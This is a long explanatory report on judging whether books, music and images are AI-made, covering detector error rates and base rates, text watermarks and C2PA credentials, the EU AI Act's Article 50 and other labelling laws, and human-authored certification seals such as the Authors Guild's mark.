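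A cancelled deal proves little, but outsiders can't tell whether the publisher found something or was merely nervous, and the writer's name is in the headlines either way. An agent who learns of a concern at nine and drops the writer the same day has no time to have an independent reader go through eleven drafts. Boréal's outside analysis took longer and produced better evidence, and the novel stayed on sale while it was done.

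After *Shy Girl*, the agent Jennifer Weltz blamed poor communication and called for more transparency about AI between authors and publishers (Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026)). Penguin Random House has trained its editors to agree on limits with authors, partly because its contracts require only "original" work, which is open to interpretation. Those talks should help with honest misunderstandings about tools like Grammarly. They wouldn't have helped Mertens much, since she and O'Keefe had already discussed AI use and signed a clause about it, but neither had a way to contest a flag.

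### Human work taken for AI

In 2025, players attacked the cover art of the video game *Little Droid* as "AI slop". The studio, Stamina Zero, said a human artist had designed it and posted a video of earlier versions of the picture. This convinced some players but not others, and several said the cover still looked like AI work even if a person had made it. The ethicists Simon Coghlan and Lucy Sparrow, who describe the case in an article republished by Nspirement, point out that some artists deliberately use the glossy, futuristic look that people associate with image generators. They also mention an Australian photographer whom a contest wrongly disqualified in 2023 because the judges thought AI had produced her entry.

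Suspicions about pictures are sometimes correct. Two artists commenting on Instagram raised doubts about Ilona Andrews's cover, which Tor later confirmed. Andrews now plans to ask for the project files of all commissioned art (Entangled Text). These files should be more informative than a novelist's drafts, because they can hold sketches and separate layers of paint that take a lot of work to fake afterwards. Such evidence can satisfy a publisher with a contract to enforce, but, as the *Little Droid* video shows, players who have already made up their minds don't have to look at it.

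### Race and style

Some writers think suspicion falls more readily on Black authors. Falade said there seemed to be "a troubling assumption" that a Black writer whose work attracts great attention could not have written it. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, makes a similar argument about Orélien. She describes a racial history in which people are too quick to suspect Black intelligence of fraud, and accuses literary institutions of shifting the blame onto one author to protect their own authority.

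Four novels are far too few to test this. Testing it would require knowing how many white debut authors with similar deals or detector scores escaped attention, and nobody reports on books that weren't questioned. The claim is also compatible with the evidence against Orélien, because prejudice can determine whose book a stranger puts through a detector first, even if the detector's result is correct.

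The evidence on style is anecdotal too, but it fits the experiments in which people took careful, neutral prose for machine writing. The novelist Andrea Bartz told WIRED she had heard of writers who got many bad reviews on Goodreads because their books read like AI. Some readers had vowed not to read anything published after 2022. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, said the organisation had heard of several people whose own writing a detector had classed as AI. She opposes making writers prove that they are human, and advises them not to accuse one another lightly (凤凰网).

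Bartz's next novel, due in 2027, is about generative AI, and she wrote its chatbot conversations and marketing copy herself in imitation of a language model's style. This gives her a particular reason to worry, because a detector may flag those pages if the imitation is good.

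## Trials of detecting, marking and labelling AI-made content

Sara O'Keefe dropped *Wild Horse Country* because of a detector's flag, and Boréal dropped Thélyson Orélien because of tags hidden in his files. Detection software looks for signs of AI in a finished work. An AI company can also add evidence when its model produces something, either as a watermark inside the work or as a signed record attached to the file. Anyone can run a detector on any text, but watermarks and records exist only if the AI company adds them.

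### How detectors learn, and how they fail

To build a detector for AI-written text, developers collect writing by people, ideally from before chatbots existed, and have language models write about the same subjects. They train a neural network on both sets, labelled by source, until its scores separate the two. Then they test it on texts not used in training and choose a score above which it reports that a text is AI-written.

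The network learns for itself what to look for, and it mostly picks up phrasing. For example, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), AI models tend to write sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y" and use the word "quietly" far more than one would expect. Deezer's detector does the same job on sound.

A detector can flag a human work (a false alarm) or fail to flag an AI work (a miss). Moving the cut-off reduces one error and increases the other. A publisher who fears a scandal will worry about misses and a writer about false alarms, but the publisher usually runs the software. Wherever the cut-off is set, a detector can also make errors because it was trained on too few examples of a genre, or on none from a new model.

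The best detectors now do well in tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues reported that the detector Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared four detectors on passages that included novel excerpts, news articles and reviews. Only Pangram kept false alarms below 0.5% without missing much AI text, so the detectors that disagreed about Mertens's novel may not deserve equal weight.

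An accused writer needs to know what share of the detector's flags are wrong, which depends on the base rate, the proportion of texts checked that are AI-generated. If 10 of a publisher's 1,000 manuscripts are AI-generated, a detector that catches all 10 and has a 1% false-alarm rate also flags about 10 human-written ones. About half its flags are then wrong, as described in the opening section. The table also covers lower false-alarm rates and a pool in which 200 of the 1,000 manuscripts are AI-generated, as in the earlier bookshop example.

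| False-alarm rate | Human authors flagged, if 10 of 1,000 are AI | Share of flags that are wrong | Human authors flagged, if 200 of 1,000 are AI | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 50% | 8 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 33% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.04% | 0.4 | 4% | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.04% |

Brookings, an American think tank, considers even a 1% false-alarm rate unlikely to be good enough for many uses, including education. The table supports this view wherever cheating is rare. At a rate of 0.04%, screening every manuscript starts to look reasonable, but only if the rate measured on test texts also holds for debut novels.

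An agent could also test only the manuscripts that already worry her. If a quarter of those are AI-generated and the detector has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 3% of the detector's flags will be wrong. This assumes that her worry and the detector's errors are unrelated, which may not be true. A writer's neutral, correct style can both make the agent suspicious and trigger a false alarm. Running the test again won't help that writer, because the style hasn't changed.

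Deezer states much lower error rates for music. It says its software may miss about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day and roughly as many human ones, so the software would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Nearly every flag would be right, but the wrong ones could add up to about 3,300 a year.

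Deezer sells this detector, so an outside test would be welcome. The low rates are plausible, partly because the task is easier than detecting AI text in a novel. Deezer looks for tracks made entirely by a generator such as Suno or Udio, which leaves traces throughout the recording, whereas a novel can mix a person's sentences with a chatbot's on every page.

### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After "The tide was out and the sky was", the likely next words might be "grey", "dark" and "pale", and a random number normally determines which one the model writes. With a watermark, that number is computed from a secret key and the previous few words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can work out which words it would have made more likely at each point and check how often the text matches. Anthropic uses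 a version of this method, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 under the name SynthID-Text.

Evidence of a watermark builds up with length. Suppose a simplified detector gives one point for every token that matches the key. Ordinary writing matches half the time by chance, so a passage of 200 tokens scores about 100, give or take 7. To hold false alarms to 1%, the threshold must be about 117 points. If watermarked text matches 61% of the time, it averages 122 points and reaches the threshold in about 80% of passages.

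OpenAI tested its own watermark, textGrain, at a 1% false-alarm target and also detected 80% of 200-token passages about psychology. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports about 95% for 400 tokens, roughly 300 words. The simplified detector would reach about 98% at that length. Some passages probably leave the model less choice than others, which would explain the gap. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to say the same thing.

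Editing weakens the signal, as the 17% in Rijo's title shows. Changing one word can also disrupt the check on the next few, because the key uses them together. A novel's length helps offset this. An 80,000-word book has about 107,000 tokens. If heavy editing left only 51% of them in agreement with the key, the simplified detector would still score the book about 1,070 points above the average for unmarked text. Only about one in a hundred unmarked books of that length would score more than 380 points above that average by chance.

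The drafters of the EU's code on marking AI content discussed a length threshold for watermarking text with the big AI companies, then set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A twelve-line elegy like "Low Water", with perhaps 100 words, falls below it. Some critics say that watermarks make AI prose worse because they influence the choice of words. In *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts. Google DeepMind also served watermarked answers to some users of its chatbot Gemini and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

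### What a watermark proves

A watermark can show that a particular company's model was probably used to produce or edit a text, but not who came up with its ideas. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that output may carry a mark even if Claude was only asked to proofread, translate or summarise a person's own writing.

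Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark doesn't distinguish grammar fixes, which the law exempts, from a full draft. The objection is weaker than it sounds for proofreading, because nearly all the words are the writer's and the few corrections may carry too faint a mark to detect. It is much stronger for translation. When Claude translates a novel, it chooses every word, so the whole book carries the mark even though a person wrote the original. A publisher who tested the English edition of a Norwegian novelist's book could get the same result as for a novel Claude had invented.

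Each company also has its own key, so to check a manuscript thoroughly, a publisher would have to ask every AI company. If ten companies each ran a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, nearly one human manuscript in ten would draw at least one false alarm. For a whole book, the companies could set a far stricter cut-off and still catch most marked text, so false alarms are mainly a problem for short pieces.

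Hardly any buyers can check a text with OpenAI's or Anthropic's detector. OpenAI opened its detector in October 2026 only to researchers and expert organisations that apply for access, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists and educational organisations, and to some businesses. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

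Even an approved tester would find Coral Hart's books hard to check for watermarks. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, but Hart uses Claude mainly for story structure, and a plot idea leaves no watermark in prose that another model writes. She prefers ChatGPT for dialogue, but OpenAI turns on its watermark by default only for eligible users in the EU, and she works in Cape Town. In OpenAI's developer API, the watermark is off everywhere unless the customer turns it on.

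### Signed records on files

Pictures, video and sound can also carry a signed record. The usual format is the Content Credential, which follows an open standard called C2PA, named after the coalition of companies and media organisations that maintains it. When an image generator or a camera makes a file, it writes a short statement of what it did, calculates a fingerprint of the file (a number that would change if the picture changed), and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature against a public certificate. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed statement that refers to the previous one, which builds up a history of the file.

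The signature is hard to forge, so a valid record, which shows that a particular tool signed the file, is much stronger evidence than a detector's statistical score. But the record is separate from the picture itself and can be lost when somebody takes a screenshot, converts the file or saves it again. An image without a record may therefore still be AI-made. OpenAI has added such records to its images since 2024. In May 2026 it also began adding SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, so that one sign may survive if the other is lost.

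Public tests are easier to find for images and audio than for text. OpenAI lets anyone check them for its marks, and Anthropic offers a free checker for files made with Claude. A shared watermark would make checking simpler. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in its transparency work.

Most people see pictures on platforms, which often don't pass on the record of how they were made. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credential attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. That autumn Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made items on several platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of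 them.

Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, quoted by Uuk, says AI companies will need to work with platforms to display the marks. Platforms have a commercial reason to be slow to do so. Pasquarelli points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it, as happened in the TikTok study.

### What shops and streaming services ask for

Sellers tell Amazon's Kindle service about their use of AI, which gives Amazon much of the information that a reader of self-published fiction would want, but the book's page doesn't show it. Displaying these declarations there would cost Amazon almost nothing and let readers choose, but it might also make sellers less truthful. Sellers who declare AI use now lose no customers by doing so, whereas a visible label would bring the disclosure penalty and give them a reason to tick "no". Amazon would then need to check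 the answers, and the only way available to check unmarked text is with a detector.

Since January 2024, Valve has asked developers who sell games on its Steam store whether their games contain AI-generated content, and it shows their descriptions to buyers on the store page. In January 2026 it reworded the form so that developers report content that players see or hear, not tools that only speed up their work. This is close to the distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted work. A count by Totally Human Media in July 2025 found that about one in five games released so far that year declared some AI use. Many developers therefore disclose AI use even when buyers can see it, though the count doesn't measure how many used AI without declaring it.

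Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would show AI use in song credits, following a standard from the music industry body DDEX. The credits can show whether AI supplied the vocals, the instruments or the post-production, which is more useful than a yes-or-no label, but listeners have to open them to find out. Labels and distributors supply the information, and the makers of The Velvet Sundown, who invented four musicians, could have left the fields blank. Spotify said it wouldn't use the information to demote songs.

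Deezer uses its own software, rather than asking uploaders, to decide which albums get the visible tag and which tracks stay out of recommendations. This is the most useful of the four arrangements for a listener who wants to avoid AI music, because it doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty.

Deezer's scheme also does the most harm when it makes a mistake, because a musician whose song Deezer wrongly flags loses recommendations as well as reputation. That is a good reason to insist on a false-alarm rate far below 1%. Its tagging is also somewhat imprecise, since one AI track is enough to tag a whole album, including the human-made songs on it. Deezer doesn't normally tag AI-assisted songs, so a singer who records her own voice over a generated backing track will usually get no tag.

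### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the broadest Western law on marking and labelling AI-made content. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, providers, who build AI systems, must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and make the marks detectable. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes and on some text about matters of public interest.

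Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output. Nobody has to mark what a system produced before August. The labelling rule for text is slightly different, because a deployer who publishes old AI-generated text after 2 August must label it if it is a kind that needs a label.

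Companies can show the European Commission that they comply by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, and 103 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the part for providers (European Commission, 2026). The list doesn't include Suno or Udio, the best-known music generators, or xAI, whose Grok writes Hart's explicit scenes. The law still applies to these companies if they serve the EU, and they have to prove in some other way that their marks are good enough.

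In July 2026 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which include examples. They don't bind the courts, but they are the best available guide to which works need a label.

The Commission lists AI-generated fantasy novels among the texts that need no label, because their purpose isn't to inform the public. The same reasoning covers Hart's romances. The chatbot's provider still has to mark the text invisibly, so a Dutch reader could buy a novel marked as AI-made on every page without being able to see the marks.

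Article 50 says that people must get the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the Commission's guidelines interpret this as the moment when somebody decides to check and uses a detection tool. People who never check therefore don't get the information. The tools that OpenAI and Anthropic have built for text aren't yet available to readers who want to check. This seems inconsistent with another passage in the guidelines, which says that providers must make detection available to the people who may be exposed to the content. Anthropic says its limited access is consistent with its commitments under the code. A regulator or a court may have to decide whether limited access is enough.

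Under the guidelines, an AI-made picture of an invented person counts as a deepfake if the person could plausibly exist and the picture would falsely appear authentic. On that reading, a photorealistic AI portrait of a made-up novelist, printed beside a made-up biography, needs a label even though the novel doesn't. The lighter rules for fiction probably don't cover the portrait, because they apply only when the audience can see that the content is fictional, and a fake author photo depends on readers believing the author is real.

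The Commission treats AI music that resembles the individual style of existing artists as a deepfake, whatever the genre. Because it counts as an artistic deepfake, the uploader must disclose the use of AI, but can do so in a way that doesn't interfere with enjoying the song. The Commission says a disclosure isn't clear if people can easily miss it, for instance because it is under layers of menus, so a line in the credits that listeners have to search for might not be clear enough.

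A generic ballad with a realistic voice that belongs to no real person is a harder case, and none of the Commission's examples covers it. The definition of a person includes voices and performances, and authenticity includes whether real people were involved, so there is a decent argument that such a song needs disclosure when its uploader presents the singer as real. An instrumental dance track with no particular artist behind it probably doesn't need disclosure.

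An AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because it couldn't mislead anyone about the world. By the same logic, a dragon on the cover of a fantasy novel isn't one either, even if buyers care a lot about who painted it. A realistic AI picture of an invented street is a deepfake if people would take it for a photograph. The rule depends on what a picture shows, while the complaint about Ilona Andrews's cover was about who made it.

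A self-published, AI-generated book on climate change needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it. A herbal guide that lists the wrong plants would probably need one too, since public health counts as a matter of public interest. A publisher doesn't have to label a book if someone with relevant knowledge checks its substance and a named person or company takes responsibility for it. A spelling check or a review by a second AI system isn't enough.

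A consultant's regulatory advice to a client needs no label because the consultant doesn't publish it. The same goes for a surveyor's report, but not for an estate agent's published photographs. Labelling rules give the least protection to the readers who rely on the work most, though ordinary contract and consumer law still apply.

The shops have few duties under Article 50. A platform that only distributes other people's work isn't a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks but doesn't oblige them to.

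The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses the lower figure applies, so a self-published author with a turnover of €100,000 risks a fine of at most €3,000. The law also covers deployers abroad who intend their output for use in Europe, so being based in South Africa wouldn't exempt Hart from a labelling duty, but the law doesn't require her to label her novels.

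### China, California and New York

The other laws differ mostly in whether they cover text and whether they require anything that a buyer can see.

| Law | In force since | AI-written romance | Song in a living singer's style | Realistic AI picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Hidden mark only | Hidden mark and a light disclosure | Hidden mark, and a label if it is a deepfake |
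| China | 1 September 2025 | Visible label and hidden mark | Visible label and hidden mark | Visible label and hidden mark |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Nothing | Hidden mark, with a visible one if the user wants it | Same as for the song |
| New York | 9 June 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Label only for a synthetic performer in an advertisement |

China's rules help buyers of fiction the most. They make no exception for novels and apply to platforms as well as AI companies. A platform checks a file's metadata for a hidden mark and labels the work as AI-generated if it finds one. If there is no mark but the uploader declares AI use, the label says that the work may be AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the work as suspected AI-generated content. These labels can show uncertainty, which Deezer's tag and most publishers'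 decisions don't.

The weak point is a provision that lets users ask an AI company for a version without the visible label if they accept the duty to label it themselves. Someone who wants to pass off an AI-written novel as human work can accept the duty and ignore it. The platform must then rely on its own detection, whose reliability depends on its error rates and on how common AI-written novels are. A "suspected" label on a human writer's novel would also lead readers to judge it somewhat more harshly, as they do AI work, even though nobody has shown that AI wrote it.

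California's AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but the legislature postponed it. Edwards (2026) notes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that it came into force on 2 August, the same day as Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The California Act covers providers with more than a million monthly users, who must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool. It leaves out text, as CEPA, a policy think tank, points out, so it doesn't help readers of novels. In one respect it serves music listeners better than the European rules do, because the detection tool must be open to the public. The United States has no federal duty of this kind.

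New York's law applies only to advertisements. It requires advertisers to disclose a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated figure that looks like a real person but isn't recognisable as a particular person. A perfume advertisement with an AI-generated model needs a notice, but a novel, album or print does not. Advertisements for films and games are exempt if they use the performer in the same way as the film or game does.

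From January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to check uploaded files for provenance records and show users what they find, and will bar them from knowingly removing the records. If the rule had applied in October 2025, most of the eight platforms in the Washington Post's test would have had to change their practices. The rule will help people who see pictures on social networks, but not people buying romance novels on Amazon, because the text has no such record.

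## Trials of certifying human-made work

Laws in Europe, California and New York don't require AI-written novels to carry a label that buyers can see, so some writers now mark their own books as human-made. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, would rather see the AI-made books labelled. In a letter to Jane Friedman, who writes a newsletter about the publishing business, she explained that the Guild settled for labelling human-made books because Congress hadn't acted, Amazon wouldn't show buyers what sellers declare, and some members wanted a way to tell readers that they hadn't used AI. By March 2026 the BBC had found at least eight schemes offering labels such as "Proudly Human", according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026).

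### What a seal has to cost

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that a signal of a hidden quality is credible only if people who lack the quality find it harder or more expensive to send. In his example, studying is harder for less able workers, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful. By the same logic, a $100 seal certifying that a text is human-written is no more informative than a free one if honest writers and people selling AI text as their own pay the same $100 and expect the same extra sales.

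A free seal that nobody checks can even mislead readers if few honest writers use it, because a small number of false claims can then make sealed books more likely than average to be AI-generated. In the earlier bookshop, 200 of 1,000 novels are AI-generated. Suppose 16 of the 800 human-written novels, or 2%, carry the seal. If two AI-generated novels also carry it, 11% of the sealed books are AI-generated, compared with 20% of the whole shop, so the seal is still useful. If ten do, the share is 38%, almost twice the shop's average.

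### The Human Authored mark

The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark for members in January 2025, initially only for single-author books (Publishers Weekly). Since March 2026 it has been open to anyone with a book published in the United States. Under the rules in the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, non-members pay $10 a title and prove their identity through an outside company, Veriff, while the Guild has already verified its members. Every author signs a licence promising that a person wrote the text, apart from a very small amount, but the Guild does not read or scan the manuscript. Each title gets a number in a public database.

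The $10 fee per title would hardly deter Coral Hart, who could certify all 370 of her AI novels for $3,700. The limit of ten titles a year, which the Authors Guild announced in March, is a much bigger obstacle, because she would need 37 years to certify them all. But the limit does nothing to stop someone who cheats more slowly. The highest-earning byline among the AI-heavy books in Chakrabarty's sample made $1.7 million from eight titles.

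Legal liability is the cost that falls mainly on cheats. An author who certifies a chatbot's novel breaks the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. Rasenberger puts the liability in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the seal would bring a cheat an extra $4,000 and the damages would be $200,000, cheating would lose money on average once the chance of having to pay rose above 2%.

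Even 2% may be optimistic. The Guild relies on its staff and the public to spot misuse, and most readers can barely tell a chatbot's prose from a person's. Rasenberger says that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no fund for it yet, so a cheat is more likely to get a warning letter and lose the listing than to be sued. Neither her letter nor the FAQ mentions a revoked certificate, which could mean that few people cheat or that hardly anybody is checking.

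Friedman told her readers that certification without independent checks "is not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't open about their AI use or who think theirs doesn't count. After talking to small presses that run the AI detector Pangram on their authors' manuscripts, she guesses that between a quarter and a half of books, especially non-fiction, contain some AI text. The Guild answers that publishers already rely on such promises, because every author who signs a book deal warrants that the work is original and no publisher checks first.

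Promises not to use AI have offered little protection once somebody raised a doubt. Sara O'Keefe's agency contract already barred AI when a detector flagged *Wild Horse Country*, and she still dropped the novel within hours. A reader risking five dollars can be more trusting. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, John Degen (2026) defends the Canadian version of the scheme, which he helped to set up, on this ground. He says his declaration is "not about proof. It's about a promise", and that he makes it only to readers.

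### Whether the Guild could check

Rasenberger's reason for not scanning manuscripts is that no detector is accurate enough, but the Guild's own test only partly supports her. For the Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), staff ran ten of the Guild's articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Sidekicker.ai scored every article as at least 71% AI-written, and ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion at 66%. But Pangram scored all ten at zero, and Originality.ai scored none above 1%.

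Ten articles are too few to show that Pangram rarely flags human writing by mistake. A tool that wrongly flagged one human-written text in five would still clear ten in a row about 11% of the time. The much larger test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which found a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, is better evidence. At that rate, screening the 5,000 titles that authors had certified by March 2026 would wrongly flag about two. The Guild could ask those authors for drafts before deciding anything, though it would have to do so privately. Some cheats would still get through, but the seal would be more reliable than it is now.

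### One logo with several rules

Britain's Society of Authors began its own Human Authored scheme in March 2026, in partnership with the Guild, and the Writers' Union of Canada followed in November. The schemes' names and logos are more alike than their rules.

In March the Authors Guild let authors use AI for outlining without any stated limit, and its June FAQ still did, as long as no AI text ended up in the book. By late November the Guild accepted AI outlining "only at a very high level" and considered using AI to develop characters and plot to be against the spirit of the mark. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists outlining as an acceptable use, with no such limit. So a novelist who took the plot and characters from a chatbot but wrote every sentence could have certified the book in the United States in March, and could still do so in Canada.

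The Guild's new position is close to Noti-Victor's test of whether AI made a central creative part of a work. But the Guild still defines "Human Authored" by the text alone, so it isn't clear that this novelist would break the licence. Certificates also don't expire, so books certified before and after the change can carry the same logo.

The Guild has also tightened its rule on editing. In June it suggested that authors ask whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim a share of the copyright. Now authors can use AI to correct errors, but a book doesn't qualify if AI rewrote whole sentences. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens would qualify if she used Grammarly as she describes, but not if she accepted many of its rewrites. Some critics want a stricter rule. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* calls the exceptions for research and outlining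 disappointing.

An honest author can also be wrong about whether their book is entirely human-made. Mia Ballard says an acquaintance used AI while editing her book *Shy Girl*. According to Rasenberger, authors are liable if they certify a book they know contains AI text, so someone in the position Ballard describes could hold a false certificate without having lied.

### Schemes that ask for more than a signature

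The other schemes differ mostly in what they ask to see.

| Scheme | Open to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored, United States | Authors of books published there | Signed licence and proof of identity |
| Human Authored, Britain | Society of Authors members, for titles from 2020 on | Signed declaration |
| Human Authored, Canada | Union members, for titles from 2020 on with one author | Signed legal declaration |
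| Books By People | Publishers that become members | Accounts of how the book was made, manuscript history and "signature analysis" |
| Verify My Writing | Writers who pay | A score of at least 95 out of 100 for human writing from Pangram |
| Proudly Human | People and organisations in several industries | A certification process that its April announcement doesn't describe |

Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* presents the company's review as an alternative to both detectors and labels that rely on trust. Faking a manuscript's history takes more effort than signing a form, so this seal should deter more cheats than Human Authored does. The company notes that Britain's Intellectual Property Office has approved its regulations, but that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone applies them to a particular novel.

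Verify My Writing, which Friedman describes, tests only the text, not the author's account of writing it. Someone can cheat by editing a chatbot's draft until it scores 95. A more skilled cheat can use a model fine-tuned on one author's books, because detectors mostly miss its prose. The seal also can't detect a borrowed plot. Proudly Human (2026) certified a company's management podcast, training and books in April. It calls its mark similar in spirit to organic or fair-trade certification, but outsiders can't yet tell whether that comparison is fair.

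### Records of the writing process

Several writers accused of using AI have offered their drafts as proof, and some software companies now sell tools that make such records harder to fake. 凤凰网 lists five from WIRED's November 2026 report: Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Between them, they record typing and revisions and attach time stamps and cryptographic fingerprints to the text.

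TimeBinder's *Timestamp Drafts* (2026) describes a service that calculates a fingerprint of a draft on the writer's own device, so the text can stay there. The service stores the fingerprint and the time on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. If somebody later questions the work, the writer can provide the file and anyone can recalculate its fingerprint. A match shows that this exact text existed by the recorded time.

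How much a timestamp helps depends on its year. One from 2019 would have come close to clearing Thélyson Orélien. A 2026 timestamp shows only that the writer had the text by then, and a chatbot could have produced it a minute earlier. Fifty weekly timestamps on a slowly growing manuscript are better evidence, since nobody can add the early ones later, but a cheat could still have a chatbot write all fifty versions in an afternoon and stamp one a week.

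Keystroke logs are meant to show that a person composed the text as they typed. Max Spero, who runs Pangram and sells a rival product, points out that a person can copy out a chatbot's text by hand or use a program that types it automatically. He is right, because a log records which keys somebody pressed and when, so it can't show that they were copying from a chatbot on a phone beside the keyboard. ObraVera's developer similarly concedes that the tool can show who registered a text and when but not whether AI wrote it.

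Logs can still make cheating expensive, which a signal has to do to be reliable. Copying out an 80,000-word novel at 40 words a minute takes about 33 hours. At $20 an hour, a typist would cost roughly $670 a book, and typing all 370 of Hart's novels would take one person about six working years. This would deter people who sell hundreds of cheap titles, but not anyone hoping for a seven-figure deal.

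Automatic typing programs can spare a cheat the work of typing out a text. *Towards Proof of Authorship*, a proposal by the programmer evancz, would make that work necessary again by having keyboards sign each key press in hardware, much as some cameras sign photographs, so that software alone couldn't fake the typing. The typist could still be copying. Timing might catch some copyists, because people tend to pause before difficult sentences when composing and type more evenly when transcribing, but a cheat can learn to imitate the pauses.

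Honest records also have gaps. Writers move between documents, draft in notebooks and dictate ideas into their phones, and no single program records all of it. A publisher could mistake a gap for a sign of guilt. A good record is most useful to a writer who already faces an accusation and has someone willing to read through it, such as the outside analyst Boréal commissioned. It is much less useful as an automatic pass-or-fail test.

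### Who uses the seals, and what a missing one means

About 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles with the Authors Guild by March 2026, according to Literary Hub. Louise Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that the Society of Authors had registered more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books after nearly six months. Degen says that close to a hundred Canadian authors had registered by the morning after the launch, and the union has almost 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text. These numbers are respectable for voluntary schemes but tiny compared with the market. Amazon was adding more than 300,000 e-books a month in late 2025, so the Guild's 5,000 titles equal less than 2% of one month's releases.

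In *Proud to be a Human Author*, the novelist Graham Edwards (2026) is proud of his certificate but worries about his older books. The British scheme excludes anything published before 2020, and he suspects that some readers will take a missing seal as a sign of AI. The Society says a missing seal implies nothing. Whether that is right depends on how many human writers use the seal. The table reuses the example of the shop with 200 AI-generated novels among 1,000, assuming that none of those 200 carries the seal.

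| Human writers who use the seal | Chance that a book without it is AI-generated |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 2% | 20.3% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |

Buyers can currently infer almost nothing from a missing seal, so it gives them little reason to doubt Edwards's older books. If nearly every human writer joined, it would become sensible to suspect unsealed books, but that suspicion would also fall on human writers who hadn't joined. In the last row, 80 of the 280 unsealed novels are by people who couldn't or didn't want to take part. Canada's scheme, for example, can't yet certify a novel with two authors.

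Nobody knows whether buyers reason this way. When Altay and Gilardi labelled half of the AI headlines as AI, readers' ratings of the unlabelled ones didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment labelled AI work, and a seal on human work may lead people to judge work without one differently.

There is also little evidence that the seal increases book sales. Friedman wrote in March 2026 that no study had shown a higher market value for certified books, and that publishers didn't seem eager to certify. Her copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction on Kindle Unlimited, disagreed with her about the demand and said that a reliable signal would be valuable. The label experiments had mixed results. People favoured persuasive writing they knew to be human, but offered hardly any more money to finish a story they thought a person had written.

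### Lessons from organic and fair-trade labels

Food has carried labels about how it was made for decades, and researchers have tested their effect on real purchases. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira published a field experiment in an American supermarket chain, where two popular coffees sold almost 10% more with a fair-trade label than with a meaningless one. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. If the same holds for books, a trusted human-made seal might slightly increase sales of a $3 romance at the same price, but publishers could charge more for the seal only on literary fiction or signed hardbacks.

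Meike Janssen and Ulrich Hamm (2012) studied how more than 2,000 buyers of organic food in six European countries responded to different organic logos. People would pay most for logos they recognised and believed to be strict, though these beliefs were often based on little knowledge of the actual rules. So a careful newcomer like Books By People could easily lose out to a better-known seal with weaker checks. The finding also suggests that eight or more competing marks will split whatever recognition there is. Amna Khan, a consumer expert at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that the competing definitions of "human-made" were already confusing people (PetaPixel). Sharing one logo among three countries therefore makes sense, and would make more sense if the three unions agreed on outlining.

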